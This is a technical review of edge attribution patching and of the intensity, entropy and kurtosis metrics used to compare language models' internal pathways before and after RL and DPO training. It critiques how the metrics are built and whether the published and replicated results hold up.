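So the signed scores of all edges entering a block add up to zero. In practice the sum is only approximately zero, because normalisation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and computers round their results. With RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, the scores cancel because its derivative removes any part of a change that points along the input, as Kramár and colleagues describe.

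If one connection has a large positive score, others entering the same block must have negative scores. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that a connection harms the model. An average of signed scores would be almost uninformative because the positive and negative scores cancel, and taking absolute values before averaging avoids this.

Taking absolute values does not help with a related problem with redundancy. Suppose two blocks write exactly the same vector and a third block receives nothing else. Removing either vector halves the length of the third block's input, but normalisation restores it, so both connections score zero. Removing both would leave the third block with no input. Perfect redundancy therefore gives the lowest possible scores here, although Zhang and colleagues read higher scores as a sign of redundancy.

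The result holds only if the replacement is zero and the sum covers every incoming term, including the embedding. The code must also take the gradient at the block's own input, before normalisation, and run the backward pass through the normalisation step. The result generally fails if the code takes the gradient after normalisation or at the shared stream. It also fails if the code treats the rescaling factor as a constant, a variant that Kramár and colleagues discuss for replacing very large components.

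One can check an implementation by dividing the sum of the signed scores entering each block by the sum of their absolute values. If the conditions hold, the ratio should be close to zero for every block. Zhang and colleagues' formula places the gradient before normalisation but does not specify whether the gradient excludes the route past the block, so the check has to be run on the code. The output layer is a useful control because no route leads past it. Its ratio should be close to zero even if the code uses the shared stream, provided that the backward pass includes the final normalisation.

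### How well the estimates match real removals

In early tests, researchers ran EAP on small models to see whether it could find circuits that had already been worked out by hand. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on three tasks in 2023. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two, and ACDC did better on the third.

They also compared the scores with the effects of real replacements in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was fairly weak, with an R² of 0.27, and they concluded that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. So EAP could often identify the important edges even when its estimates of their effects were badly wrong.

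Recovering a known circuit is also a weaker test than it appears, because a circuit can contain most of the known components and still fail to preserve the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues instead tested whether a circuit is faithful. They left the circuit's edges unchanged, replaced the activations on all other edges with those from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained, with 1 for full performance and 0 for none. On a task where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives an object, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the components in the circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of zero.

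Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed an essential connection, from the embedding to the first feed-forward block, which EAP-IG found. But on the task of naming the recipient, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen from real replacements quickly exceeded 0.8. Hanna and colleagues later found that EAP-IG also outperformed EAP in two larger models, with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, but they did not compute real replacement scores for them.

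The evidence that EAP-IG estimates the effects more accurately than EAP is mixed. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, always more strongly than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its ranking overlapped more with the true ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. EAP-IG seems to do well because it gets a few crucial edges right. Finding a circuit requires this, but it matters much less for an average over all edges.

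Kramár and colleagues tested single components rather than edges, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Gradient estimates found the most important neurons and parts of attention heads with much less compute than the alternatives they tried. The estimates worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, which is mildly encouraging for scoring ordinary prose. But Kramár and colleagues compared only rankings, and they present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones. They are also less sure that the method suits whole layers, because the effect of a larger change is less likely to be linear.

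*MIB* (2025) later introduced a shared benchmark for interpretability methods. Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best at locating circuits on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. The competition scored faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, so its results also give little evidence of how accurate each edge's score is.

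### How much the scores vary

Even exact scores vary from one input to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient, separately for each input. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. The gradient estimates were noisier still, because they added approximation error to the real differences between inputs. The prompts in this task all follow a few templates, so mathematical problems may well produce more variation.

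Averaging over questions reduces this noise but does not remove it. If an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error over 100 questions is 0.005, or 5 per cent of the mean. If two models are compared on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 7 per cent of the mean. Using the same questions for both models should reduce it, if questions that score high in one model also tend to score high in the other. The noise in an average over all edges may be smaller, but it can't be estimated by dividing by the square root of the number of edges, because a question that raises one edge's score is likely to raise many others. Resampling whole questions and measuring how much the average varies is safer.

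The set of edges that a method selects can be even less stable. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that EAP-IG selects significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same distribution. The paper tests a variant called CEAP on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. It divides the data into four samples, finds a circuit from each, and compares every pair with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. Two 100-edge circuits that share 67 edges have an index of about 0.5. CEAP gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG at similar faithfulness.

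The same paper found that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, so it analyses each template separately. A set of mathematical problems mixes many kinds of question, so a difference in the top edges before and after reinforcement learning may come from training or from the sample of problems. A fair baseline is the difference in top edges between two samples scored with the same model.

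Zhang and colleagues scored whole blocks, replaced outputs with zero, and computed the loss over many tokens of free text. None of these studies tested EAP in that form. Scoring whole blocks and replacing outputs with zero both tend to make the change larger, and a straight-line approximation is least reliable for large changes.

A comparison between two models can be valid even if the estimates contain errors. If EAP doubles every effect in both models, the ratio of one model's effects to the other's is still correct. But the comparison can mislead if training changes the error, for instance by making the model more confident and its loss flatter.

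A researcher can test for this by choosing 40 edges across the whole range of estimated scores and measuring the exact effect of removing each one on 20 questions in both models. This takes only 1,600 forward passes, plus 40 for the intact models. Plotting the exact effects against the estimates gives a slope for each model. If the slope is 0.5 in both, the comparison is probably sound. If it is 0.5 before training and 0.7 afterwards, an unchanged average score would mean that the real effects had risen by about 40 per cent.

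## Reducing the scores to intensity, entropy and kurtosis

With about 2,000 edges and 100 questions, EAP produces about 200,000 scores per model for each combination of dataset and truncation fraction. Zhang and colleagues put the scores for question k in a matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾, with a row for each of the nₒ outputs and a column for each of the nᵢ inputs. They then reduce all n matrices to three numbers.

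### Three formulas

Activation intensity is the average size of a score, ignoring its sign:

$$\text{Intensity} = \frac{1}{n\, n_o n_i} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{o,i} \left| W^{(k)}_{oi} \right|$$

Intensity rises as scores get larger. Zhang and colleagues take it to measure both how many pathways are active and how strongly, but a mean can't separate the two. For example, ten edges that each score 1 have the same intensity as nine that score 0 and one that scores 10.

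Because the loss is an average over tokens, an edge's score is the average of its effects on the individual tokens in the scored stretch. The formula takes the absolute value only after this averaging, so an edge that scores +0.3 on half of the tokens and −0.3 on the other half gets zero.

Longer stretches allow more of this cancellation. If the signs varied independently from token to token, the typical score would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so it would fall by a factor of 4.1 between α = 0.03 and α = 0.5. DeepSeek-Math's intensity on MATH before reinforcement learning falls about fourfold over that range, although the openings of answers may also differ from the rest in other ways. Intensities are comparable only when the scored stretches have the same length.

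Information complexity is an entropy. One pools the absolute values of all scores from all questions, sorts them into B bins by size, and writes p_b for the share of scores in bin b:

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log (p_b + \varepsilon)$$

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when a bin is empty. The entropy is zero when every score falls into the same bin and is largest, at log B, when all B bins hold the same number of scores.

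Zhang and colleagues interpret higher entropy as a greater diversity of active pathways. This is easy to misunderstand, because the entropy measures how varied the sizes of the scores are, not how evenly the total score is divided among the edges. If ten edges all score exactly 1, the total is divided as evenly as possible, but the entropy is zero.

Distribution kurtosis measures the weight of the tails. For each question, one computes the excess kurtosis of the signed scores, then averages over questions:

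$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \frac{u_k}{v_k^2} - 3 \right)$$

Here vₖ is the average squared deviation of question k's scores from their mean, and uₖ is the average fourth power of the same deviations. Because of the fourth power, a score ten times as far from the mean adds 10,000 times as much to the numerator. Kurtosis therefore rises when a few edges have scores far from the rest, and falls when those scores shrink or the other scores grow to similar values.

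Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis gives a normal distribution an excess kurtosis of zero. Other distributions can also have a value of about zero, such as one in which 21 per cent of the edges have one score and the other 79 per cent have another. The lowest possible value is −2, which occurs when half the edges have one score and half have another.

The highest possible value depends on the number of entries. For N entries it is

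$$N - 5 + \frac{1}{N-1}$$

which occurs when one score differs from all the others and the others are identical. A deeper model, or one divided into attention heads instead of whole blocks, can therefore reach a much higher kurtosis. It makes sense to compare kurtosis before and after training, but not between models with different numbers of edges.

Kurtosis is also the only one of the three metrics that depends on signs. Suppose ten scores all have absolute value 1. The excess kurtosis is −2 if five are positive and five negative, but 5.11 if nine are positive and one is negative. The intensity is 1 and the entropy is zero in both cases.

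### A worked example

Suppose a researcher scores a model's ten edges on ten questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, all scores are zero or positive. In the reference model, nine edges score 0 on each question and one scores 10.

The mean is 1, so nine scores lie 1 below the mean and one lies 9 above it. The average squared deviation is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9, and the average fourth power of the deviations is (9 × 1 + 6,561)/10 = 657. The excess kurtosis is 657/81 − 3 = 5.11, the highest value possible for ten scores. The entropy is calculated from five bins of equal width between the smallest and largest scores. The lowest bin holds 90 per cent of the scores and the highest holds 10 per cent, so the entropy, using natural logarithms, is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325.

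Training might have produced any of three models, A, B or C. In A, every score has doubled. In B, five edges score 1 and five score 3 on each question. C is the same as B, except that one score of 3 on one question has become 100.

| Model | Intensity | Kurtosis | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: nine scores of 0 and one of 10 | 1 | 5.11 | 0.325 |
| A: every score doubled | 2 | 5.11 | 0.325 |
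| B: five scores of 1 and five of 3 | 2 | −2 | 0.693 |
| C: B with one 3 replaced by 100 | 2.97 | −1.29 | 0.056 |

Models A and B have the same intensity for different reasons. In A, every score has doubled, which preserves the pattern exactly. A steeper loss could double the scores without any change in the activations. In B, the inactive edges have become active, and the gap between the dominant edge and the others has mostly closed. B also has higher intensity, higher entropy and lower kurtosis, the combination that Zhang and colleagues associate with online reinforcement learning.

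In C, one large score in a hundred reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.056. The bins now cover the range from 1 to 100, so each is 19.8 wide, and the scores of 1 and 3 fall into the same bin. That bin holds 99 per cent of the scores, and the difference between 1 and 3 no longer affects the entropy. Intensity rises because the large score raises the mean.

Kurtosis changes much less because the formula computes it separately for each question and then averages the results. The affected question rises from −2 to about 5.10 and the other nine stay at −2, so the average is −1.29, still well below the reference. If the formula pooled all 100 scores, as the entropy formula does, the kurtosis would be about 93.

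Tan and colleagues found the same combination in a model trained with GRPO. Its entropy nearly collapsed, while its intensity rose and its kurtosis fell. A few extreme scores could have caused this, and a histogram of the scores would show whether they did.

### How the histogram settings change the entropy

Adding a single bin can change whether the entropy appears to have collapsed or risen. If the range in C is divided into 49 equal bins instead of five, the first bin ends at 3.02, so the scores of 1 and 3 still fall together and the entropy is still 0.056. With 50 bins, the first bin ends at 2.98, so the two groups separate and the entropy rises to 0.742, which is higher than in B.

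Real scores take many different values, so the jumps will usually be smaller, but the number of bins still affects the entropy. If scores are spread evenly over their range, five bins give an entropy of 1.61 and ten bins give 2.30. Entropy also depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the reference model's entropy would be 0.469 instead of 0.325.

Using one fixed range for both models prevents the largest score from stretching the bins, but the code then needs a rule for scores outside the range. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 and training doubles every score, as in A. If the code drops the scores of 20, only zeros remain and the entropy falls to zero. If it puts them in the top bin, the entropy stays at 0.325.

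Zhang and colleagues do not state the number of histogram bins, the range or the value of ε in their paper, so these settings are unknown unless the code they link to specifies them. It is also unclear whether the two models in a pair shared the same bins, which matters more for the comparison than how many bins there were.

Even without the settings, the published entropy values are informative. Many are close to 0.20, and putting 95 per cent of the scores in one bin and 5 per cent in another gives an entropy of 0.20. Moving another 2 per cent into the smaller group would raise it to 0.25. The entropy could rise by the same amount if only the largest score fell, because the bins would become narrower and some of the unchanged scores would cross a boundary.

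At these values, the entropy depends mostly on the few largest scores, which also dominate the kurtosis. A rise in entropy and a fall in kurtosis may therefore have a single cause, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence for greater diversity.

Pooling the questions also makes the entropy depend on how much the questions differ in scale. Suppose that in B the model is less confident on five of the ten questions, and all the scores on those questions are ten times larger. The pooled scores are now 1, 3, 10 and 30 in equal numbers, and five bins give an entropy of 1.04 instead of 0.693. Yet on every question the pattern across edges is unchanged, and the kurtosis is still −2.

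Dividing each question's scores by their sum before pooling them removes this effect. Bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, with the same boundaries for both models, would then probably work best. Such bins can still separate small scores when a few are very large. Zeros need their own bin because they have no logarithm.

### Entries for connections that cannot exist

Edges run only from earlier blocks to later ones, but the matrix has a position for every pair of sender and receiver. A 28-layer model has 57 senders (the embedding and 56 blocks) and 57 receivers (the 56 blocks and the output layer), so its matrix has 3,249 positions, of which only 1,653 correspond to possible connections.

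Zhang and colleagues list only forward edges when they define the graph, but their formulas average over the whole matrix. They don't say what the impossible positions contain. The likeliest choice is zero, which would affect each metric differently:

- Intensity would be about half as large in both models, because 51 per cent of the positions are real edges. The percentage change from training would be the same.
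- Kurtosis would roughly double. If the signed scores average close to zero, as they should when the scores entering each block cancel, then an excess kurtosis of 200 over the real edges becomes 396 over the whole matrix.
- Entropy could move either way. Adding ten zeros per question to the worked example lowers the reference model's entropy from 0.325 to 0.199, but raises B's from 0.693 to 1.04. The zeros more than double the apparent effect of training.

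The fastest way to compute the scores is to multiply all the stored outputs by all the stored gradients in one matrix operation, but this also produces a number for every impossible connection. These numbers are meaningless and generally not zero, so the code has to exclude them before it computes any of the metrics.

Zhang and colleagues must have included more entries in their kurtosis calculation than the restricted set of edges they list (see the previous section). For a 28-layer model, that set has 868 edges, which limits excess kurtosis to about 863. Yet they report 1,270 for the 28-layer Distilled-Qwen model on MATH before reinforcement learning. They could have used all 1,653 forward edges or the whole matrix, since both would allow a value that high.

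### The same numbers from different pathways

None of the three formulas uses the position of a score in the matrix. Shuffling the scores among the edges, separately for each question, does not alter any of the three metrics, so the metrics cannot show which pathways changed.

In the reference model of the worked example, one edge scores 10 on each of the ten questions. It could be the same edge every time, so that the model always uses one fixed route, or a different edge for each question. Most people would call the pathways more diverse in the second case, but both cases give an intensity of 1, a kurtosis of 5.11 and an entropy of 0.325.

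The same applies when comparing a model before and after training. If reinforcement learning moved all the important computation from early layers to late ones, and the new edges had the same scores as the old, none of the metrics would change. A change in the metrics shows only that the collection of scores is different. Zhang and colleagues infer from higher intensity and lower kurtosis that many weakly active edges became more active. This is one possible explanation, but confirming it requires following individual edges from one model to the other.

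They do this for one case, by mapping the relative change in each edge of the Mistral model on MATH at α = 0.5. They also measure how much the pattern of scores varies between questions within each model:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \operatorname{corr}\left(W^{(k)}, W^{(l)}\right)$$

If the model uses the same edge on every question, all the correlations are 1 and D is 0. If it uses a different edge for each question, the correlations are slightly negative (−0.11) and D is 1.11. D is much closer to the ordinary meaning of diverse pathways than the histogram entropy is. But noisy scores also lower the correlations and so raise D, and D doesn't identify which edges training changed.

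Zhang and colleagues also compute an entropy over each node's outgoing edges. This measure preserves where a signal comes from, but it would not change if the scores were shuffled among that node's receivers.

Even tracking individual edges would not fully answer Tan and colleagues' objection that activity is not control, because an edge can change a lot during training without contributing to the improvement.

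### More robust summaries

Three further statistics avoid most of these problems, and all of them can use the scores that a researcher already has.

Quantiles show which part of the distribution changed. The q-quantile is the smallest value x for which at least a share q of the absolute scores are no larger than x:

$$Q_q = \min \{\, x : \operatorname{share}(|W| \le x) \ge q \,\}$$

It is useful to divide the trained model's score quantiles by the reference model's, for example at the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile. If training has multiplied every score by the same factor, the ratios are all equal, and a change in the gradient is a likely explanation. If the ratio is 2 at the median and 1 at the 99th percentile, the scores of the weaker edges have increased relative to those of the strongest.

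The participation ratio estimates how many edges carry most of the total. For the scores w₁, …, w_N on one question, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i |w_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when a single edge accounts for the whole total and N when all edges have scores of the same size. On each question in B it is 20²/(5 × 1 + 5 × 9) = 8, so the total is spread about as widely across the ten edges as it would be across eight equal ones. Scaling all the scores or adding zeros for impossible connections doesn't change it, and calculating it doesn't require binning the scores.

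A single huge score affects it, so one should compute it for each question and report the median. The table gives the results for the worked example.

| Model | 75th percentile | 99th percentile | Median participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| A: every score doubled | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| B: five scores of 1 and five of 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C: B with one 3 replaced by 100 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

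A now looks different from B and C, which look the same. A researcher should still report the largest score separately, because an extreme value may come from a real effect on one question or from a fault in the code.

The participation ratio also makes kurtosis easier to interpret. If one uses squared scores in place of absolute ones, and the signed scores average zero, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis} + 3 = \frac{N}{PR_2}, \qquad PR_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

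For a 28-layer model, an excess kurtosis of 400 on one question means PR₂ is about 4 if the matrix contains only the 1,653 real edges, or about 8 if it also contains zeros for impossible edges. Either way, a few edges dominate. Squaring gives the largest scores more weight, so PR₂ is usually lower than PR.

Tan and colleagues apply a participation ratio to their control coefficients and find that control is spread over many components for each family of tasks. Their training method penalises a sum of squared shares, which has the form of an inverse participation ratio. They use this sum to measure how much different families of tasks depend on the same pattern of control.

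Neither quantiles nor participation ratios are sensitive to shuffling, so a comparison also needs a statistic that matches each edge with itself. One option is Spearman's rank correlation. For each model, average the absolute score of every edge over the questions, then rank the edges from strongest to weakest. If dₑ is the difference between an edge's two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_e d_e^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

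A value of 1 means that training left the order of the edges unchanged. Randomly shuffling the edges of one model would bring the value close to zero but leave intensity, entropy and kurtosis the same.

Sampling noise also lowers the correlation, so ρ needs the same kind of baseline as a comparison of top edges. If ρ is 0.90 both between the reference and trained models and between two sets of questions on the reference model, it gives no evidence that training reordered the edges.

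With many edges, the correlation depends mostly on the weak ones because there are so many of them. If a model had 1,653 edges and training swapped the strongest with the weakest, ρ would fall only from 1 to 0.993. The Jaccard index of the 50 strongest edges in each model would fall further, from 1 to 0.96.

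## What the three metrics showed in trained models

Zhang and colleagues computed the three metrics for four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In the three pairs trained with online RL, the edge scores usually became larger, more varied in size (higher entropy) and less dominated by a few extreme values (lower kurtosis). In the pair trained with DPO, only the drop in kurtosis was consistent. Tan and colleagues later repeated the measurements on models they had trained themselves. They again found larger scores and lower kurtosis after online RL, but entropy fell in most of their comparisons.

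### Four pairs of models

The developers of the four pairs used different data and rewards:

- **DeepSeek-Math** went through SFT on mathematical datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, and then GRPO on those two.
- **Mistral** went through SFT on a dataset called MetaMATH and then PPO on GSM8K and MATH. Its reward came from Math-Shepherd, a model that scores each step of a solution.
- **Distilled-Qwen** learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then went through GRPO on mathematics and programming problems.
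- **Qwen2.5** went through SFT on MATH and a second mathematical dataset, and then several rounds of DPO.

With three benchmarks and four truncation fractions, there were 48 possible comparisons. Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory on seven, including all of Distilled-Qwen's at α = 0.3 and α = 0.5. Of the remaining 41 comparisons, 30 involve online RL and 11 involve DPO.

The table gives MATH results for all four pairs at α = 0.1, the longest stretch of text for which all four have values. Intensity is in thousandths.

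| Pair | Intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 1.10 → 1.31 | 0.172 → 0.247 | 357 → 223 |
| Mistral, PPO | 0.676 → 0.771 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | 0.451 → 0.559 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 0.695 → 0.690 | 0.160 → 0.134 | 544 → 483 |

Kurtosis changed by a much larger percentage than intensity. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH at α = 0.5, intensity rose by 7 per cent, from 5.64 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.02 × 10⁻⁴, and entropy rose from 0.271 to 0.293, while kurtosis fell by 38 per cent, from 303 to 189. Across all 30 online comparisons, the median change was about +11 per cent for intensity and about −29 per cent for kurtosis.

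### How consistent the changes were

Zhang and colleagues describe the effects of online RL as robust. Counting the direction of each change in their results gives the following totals:

| Pair | Comparisons | Intensity up | Entropy up | Kurtosis down | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 12 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| Mistral, PPO | 12 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
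| All online RL | 30 | 26 | 24 | 27 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 11 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 2 |

Intensity fell after online RL in four cases, all in DeepSeek-Math. Three were on College Math, where intensity fell by 6 per cent at α = 0.03, 2 per cent at α = 0.1 and 0.5 per cent at α = 0.3, but rose by 2 per cent at α = 0.5. The fourth was on GSM8K, where it fell by 10 per cent at α = 0.03. DeepSeek-Math also had the only case where entropy was the same before and after training, at 0.156.

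All the exceptions for kurtosis and entropy come from Mistral. At α = 0.03, its kurtosis rose and its entropy fell on all three benchmarks. Its entropy also fell on College Math at α = 0.1 and α = 0.3. Mistral's intensity at α = 0.03 rose by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6, but this means little because the starting values were below one millionth. They were that small because the model was almost certain of its opening words.

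Zhang and colleagues point out that the exceptions become rarer as α increases, and the counts support this. DeepSeek-Math and Mistral have results at every α and together give six comparisons at each value. All three metrics changed in the expected direction in one of the six comparisons at α = 0.03, four at α = 0.1, four at α = 0.3 and all six at α = 0.5. Distilled-Qwen has no results at the two largest values, so the evidence from the longest stretches comes from only two pairs.

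The 30 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from only three trained models and the first 3 per cent of an answer is also part of the first 10 per cent. If they were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, 26 or more rises would occur about three times in 100,000. If one counts each pair once, three rises out of three would happen by chance one time in eight.

Mistral's intensity rose in all 12 of its comparisons, so the random choice of questions probably doesn't explain the rise. But all 12 used the same trained model, so they don't show whether a second PPO run would produce the same change.

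Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are noise. Tan and colleagues' entropy values give a rough idea of how large the noise might be. On sets of 73 to 100 questions, the standard deviation was typically about 0.03. If Zhang and colleagues' values are equally noisy and the errors of the two models are independent, the difference between two values has a standard deviation of about 0.04. Only about a third of the 24 rises in entropy are more than twice that. The smallest, from 0.208 to 0.209, is too small to count as evidence.

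### The window matters more than the training

For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, reinforcement learning raised intensity by 4 to 19 per cent, depending on α. Without any training, changing α from 0.5 to 0.03 raised it about fourfold. Kurtosis also depends on the window. Before preference training, going from the shortest window to the longest raised Qwen2.5's kurtosis on College Math from 457 to 915 but lowered DeepSeek-Math's from 471 to 331.

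The choice of α can change the sign of the result for the same two sets of weights. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell by 10 per cent at α = 0.03, which covers only the opening of each answer, and rose by 13 per cent at α = 0.5, which covers the first half. A researcher could therefore have concluded that GRPO weakened or strengthened the model's connections, depending on how much of each answer they measured.

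### More pathways, or only different scores

Zhang and colleagues take the rise in intensity to mean that online RL increases both the number of active connections and their strength. They take higher entropy and lower kurtosis to mean that the model uses more varied pathways and relies less on a few of them. In their view, information can then reach the output by several routes, which would make the model more flexible on new problems.

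Three further measurements support this. A map of Mistral's edges on MATH at α = 0.5 shows that many of them scored higher after PPO. Scores also varied more from one question to another after online RL, as measured by one minus the average correlation between questions. The entropy of each block's outgoing edges rose in most combinations of model, benchmark and α.

The map covers only one model on one benchmark, and the greater variation between questions could also come from noisier scores. None of these measurements shows that the changes improved the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this causally by training a smaller model at two sampling temperatures.

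The paper was first posted in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. Its abstract has two versions, which differ in how broad a claim they make. The version in the paper refers to results "across multiple model families" and suggests that the internal changes may explain why reinforcement learning generalises better. The version on the conference page for ICLR 2026, where the paper appeared, adds "and mathematical datasets" to the first phrase and refers only to "mathematical generalization". It also describes the first effect as a rise in average activation intensity. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since all three benchmarks contain only mathematical problems.

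### Why DPO might differ

Under DPO, intensity changed by no more than 5 per cent. It rose in three comparisons, fell in seven and tied in one. Entropy rose in six and fell in five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO does not reliably produce the internal changes they found after PPO and GRPO.

They attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. In PPO and GRPO, the current model generates new answers throughout training, so its answers change as it does, and the reward can reinforce solutions that it would not have generated at the start. In DPO, as they describe it, the starting model generates the answers once, and training only adjusts how likely the model is to produce the better or worse answer in each pair. They compare this to SFT, which also uses a fixed set of texts, and argue that training on a fixed set cannot make the model use a broader range of pathways.

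This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the Qwen2.5 pair may be a poor test of it. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained model in that pair as the product of iterative DPO, and they cite a work titled *Online-DPO-R1* for it. In iterative DPO, the latest model usually generates new answers before each round of training. If that happened here, the training text was not fixed, and the model's training falls somewhere between the two kinds that the hypothesis contrasts.

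The explanation also implies that further SFT on a fixed dataset should leave intensity roughly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by measuring the models before and after SFT, but all their comparisons start from the SFT checkpoint. A more direct test would run GRPO, DPO on fixed pairs, and DPO on pairs that the current model rewrites after each round, all from the same checkpoint and with the same questions. If the change in intensity depends mainly on the source of the text, DPO on rewritten pairs should give results closer to GRPO's than to those of DPO on fixed pairs.

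*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work that suggests another reason why DPO might leave the averages unchanged. In that work, DPO left a pretrained ability in place and trained the model to bypass it. A bypass through a few edges could change the model's behaviour considerably but have little effect on an average over more than 1,600 edges. Zhang and colleagues' averages cannot distinguish such a bypass from a general lack of internal change.

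Kurtosis does not fit the contrast between DPO and online RL, because it fell in all 11 DPO comparisons. The falls were mostly smaller, with a median of 13 per cent against 29 per cent for online RL, but the ranges overlap, so the change in kurtosis alone can't identify the training method. On GSM8K at α = 0.03, kurtosis fell by 16 per cent in the DPO pair and by 10 per cent in the Distilled-Qwen pair, which used GRPO. These two pairs have the same number of layers, so the number of edges doesn't explain the difference. If lower kurtosis means that a model depends less on a few dominant connections, as Zhang and colleagues propose, then DPO had this effect too.

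The DPO model also improved without a rise in intensity. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7 to 82.6 per cent, a gain of 6.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-Math gained 6.4 points on the same benchmark, with higher intensity at every α. On GSM8K, the DPO model's accuracy fell from 92.2 to 92.0 per cent, yet its entropy rose in all four comparisons. On MATH, its entropy fell in two of three comparisons despite the gain in accuracy.

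A model can therefore become much better at a benchmark without its edge scores becoming larger or more varied. Online RL could still work partly through such changes, since different training methods might improve a model in different ways. But the changes are now less convincing as a general explanation of why accuracy rises.

### The replication on mathematics, code and logic

Tan and colleagues measured the same three metrics on Qwen2.5-7B after training it on a mixture of mathematics, programming and logic problems, 3,000 of each. They trained one version with ordinary GRPO and another with CD-RFT, their variant of GRPO that discourages different families of tasks from depending on the same pattern of control. They trained two more versions with the same methods plus a KL penalty.

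They compared each version with the untrained model on three benchmarks: MATH-500, the Python programming problems in MBPP, and the logic puzzles in Logic-graph. Intensity rose and kurtosis fell in all 12 comparisons. This extends Zhang and colleagues' result beyond mathematics and to a model that had not gone through SFT.

All 12 comparisons start from Qwen2.5-7B, and Tan and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. So the result is strong evidence that these changes occur in that model across different tasks, but weaker evidence about other models. Tan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B but did not report the three metrics for it.

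Entropy behaved differently. It fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a rise in 24 of 30. None of the three rises was as large as twice its standard error. The results on MBPP show how unstable the metric was:

| Model | Intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis | MBPP accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00157 | 0.255 | 542 | 42.3 | 35.9 |
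| GRPO | 0.00310 | 0.015 | 479 | 47.6 | 40.4 |
| CD-RFT | 0.00165 | 0.270 | 499 | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.00260 | 0.020 | 424 | 48.4 | 39.0 |
| CD-RFT with KL penalty | 0.00273 | 0.011 | 433 | 49.6 | 39.5 |

Accuracy here is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and overall accuracy is the average across the three domains. The untrained model's values come from only one of the four sets of questions, so the changes for the other three are approximate.

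GRPO reduced the entropy from 0.255 to 0.015, while CD-RFT left it almost unchanged. Both models solved more problems after training. The GRPO model's accuracy rose by five points even though its entropy nearly vanished, which would be unexpected if entropy measured a diversity of pathways that helps a model reason.

Without the KL penalty, entropy stayed high under CD-RFT and collapsed under GRPO on MATH-500 and MBPP, a contrast that Tan and colleagues emphasise. On Logic-graph, ordinary GRPO left entropy at 0.496, against 0.491 before training. With the penalty, entropy also collapsed under CD-RFT, to 0.036 on MATH-500, 0.011 on MBPP and 0.080 on Logic-graph. The contrast therefore doesn't show that their method protects entropy in general, though it supports their broader conclusion that entropy alone cannot show what reinforcement learning changed.

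### Could a few extreme scores explain the collapse?

One possible cause of the collapse is that a few extreme scores stretched the histogram's range until almost all the others fell into the lowest bin. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues test this, but Tan and colleagues' figures offer some support for it.

Extreme scores would raise the average and lower the entropy, so models with higher intensity should have lower entropy. This holds for all four trained versions on MATH-500 and Logic-graph. On MBPP, it holds except that the two models with the highest intensities are in reverse order, with entropies of 0.015 and 0.011.

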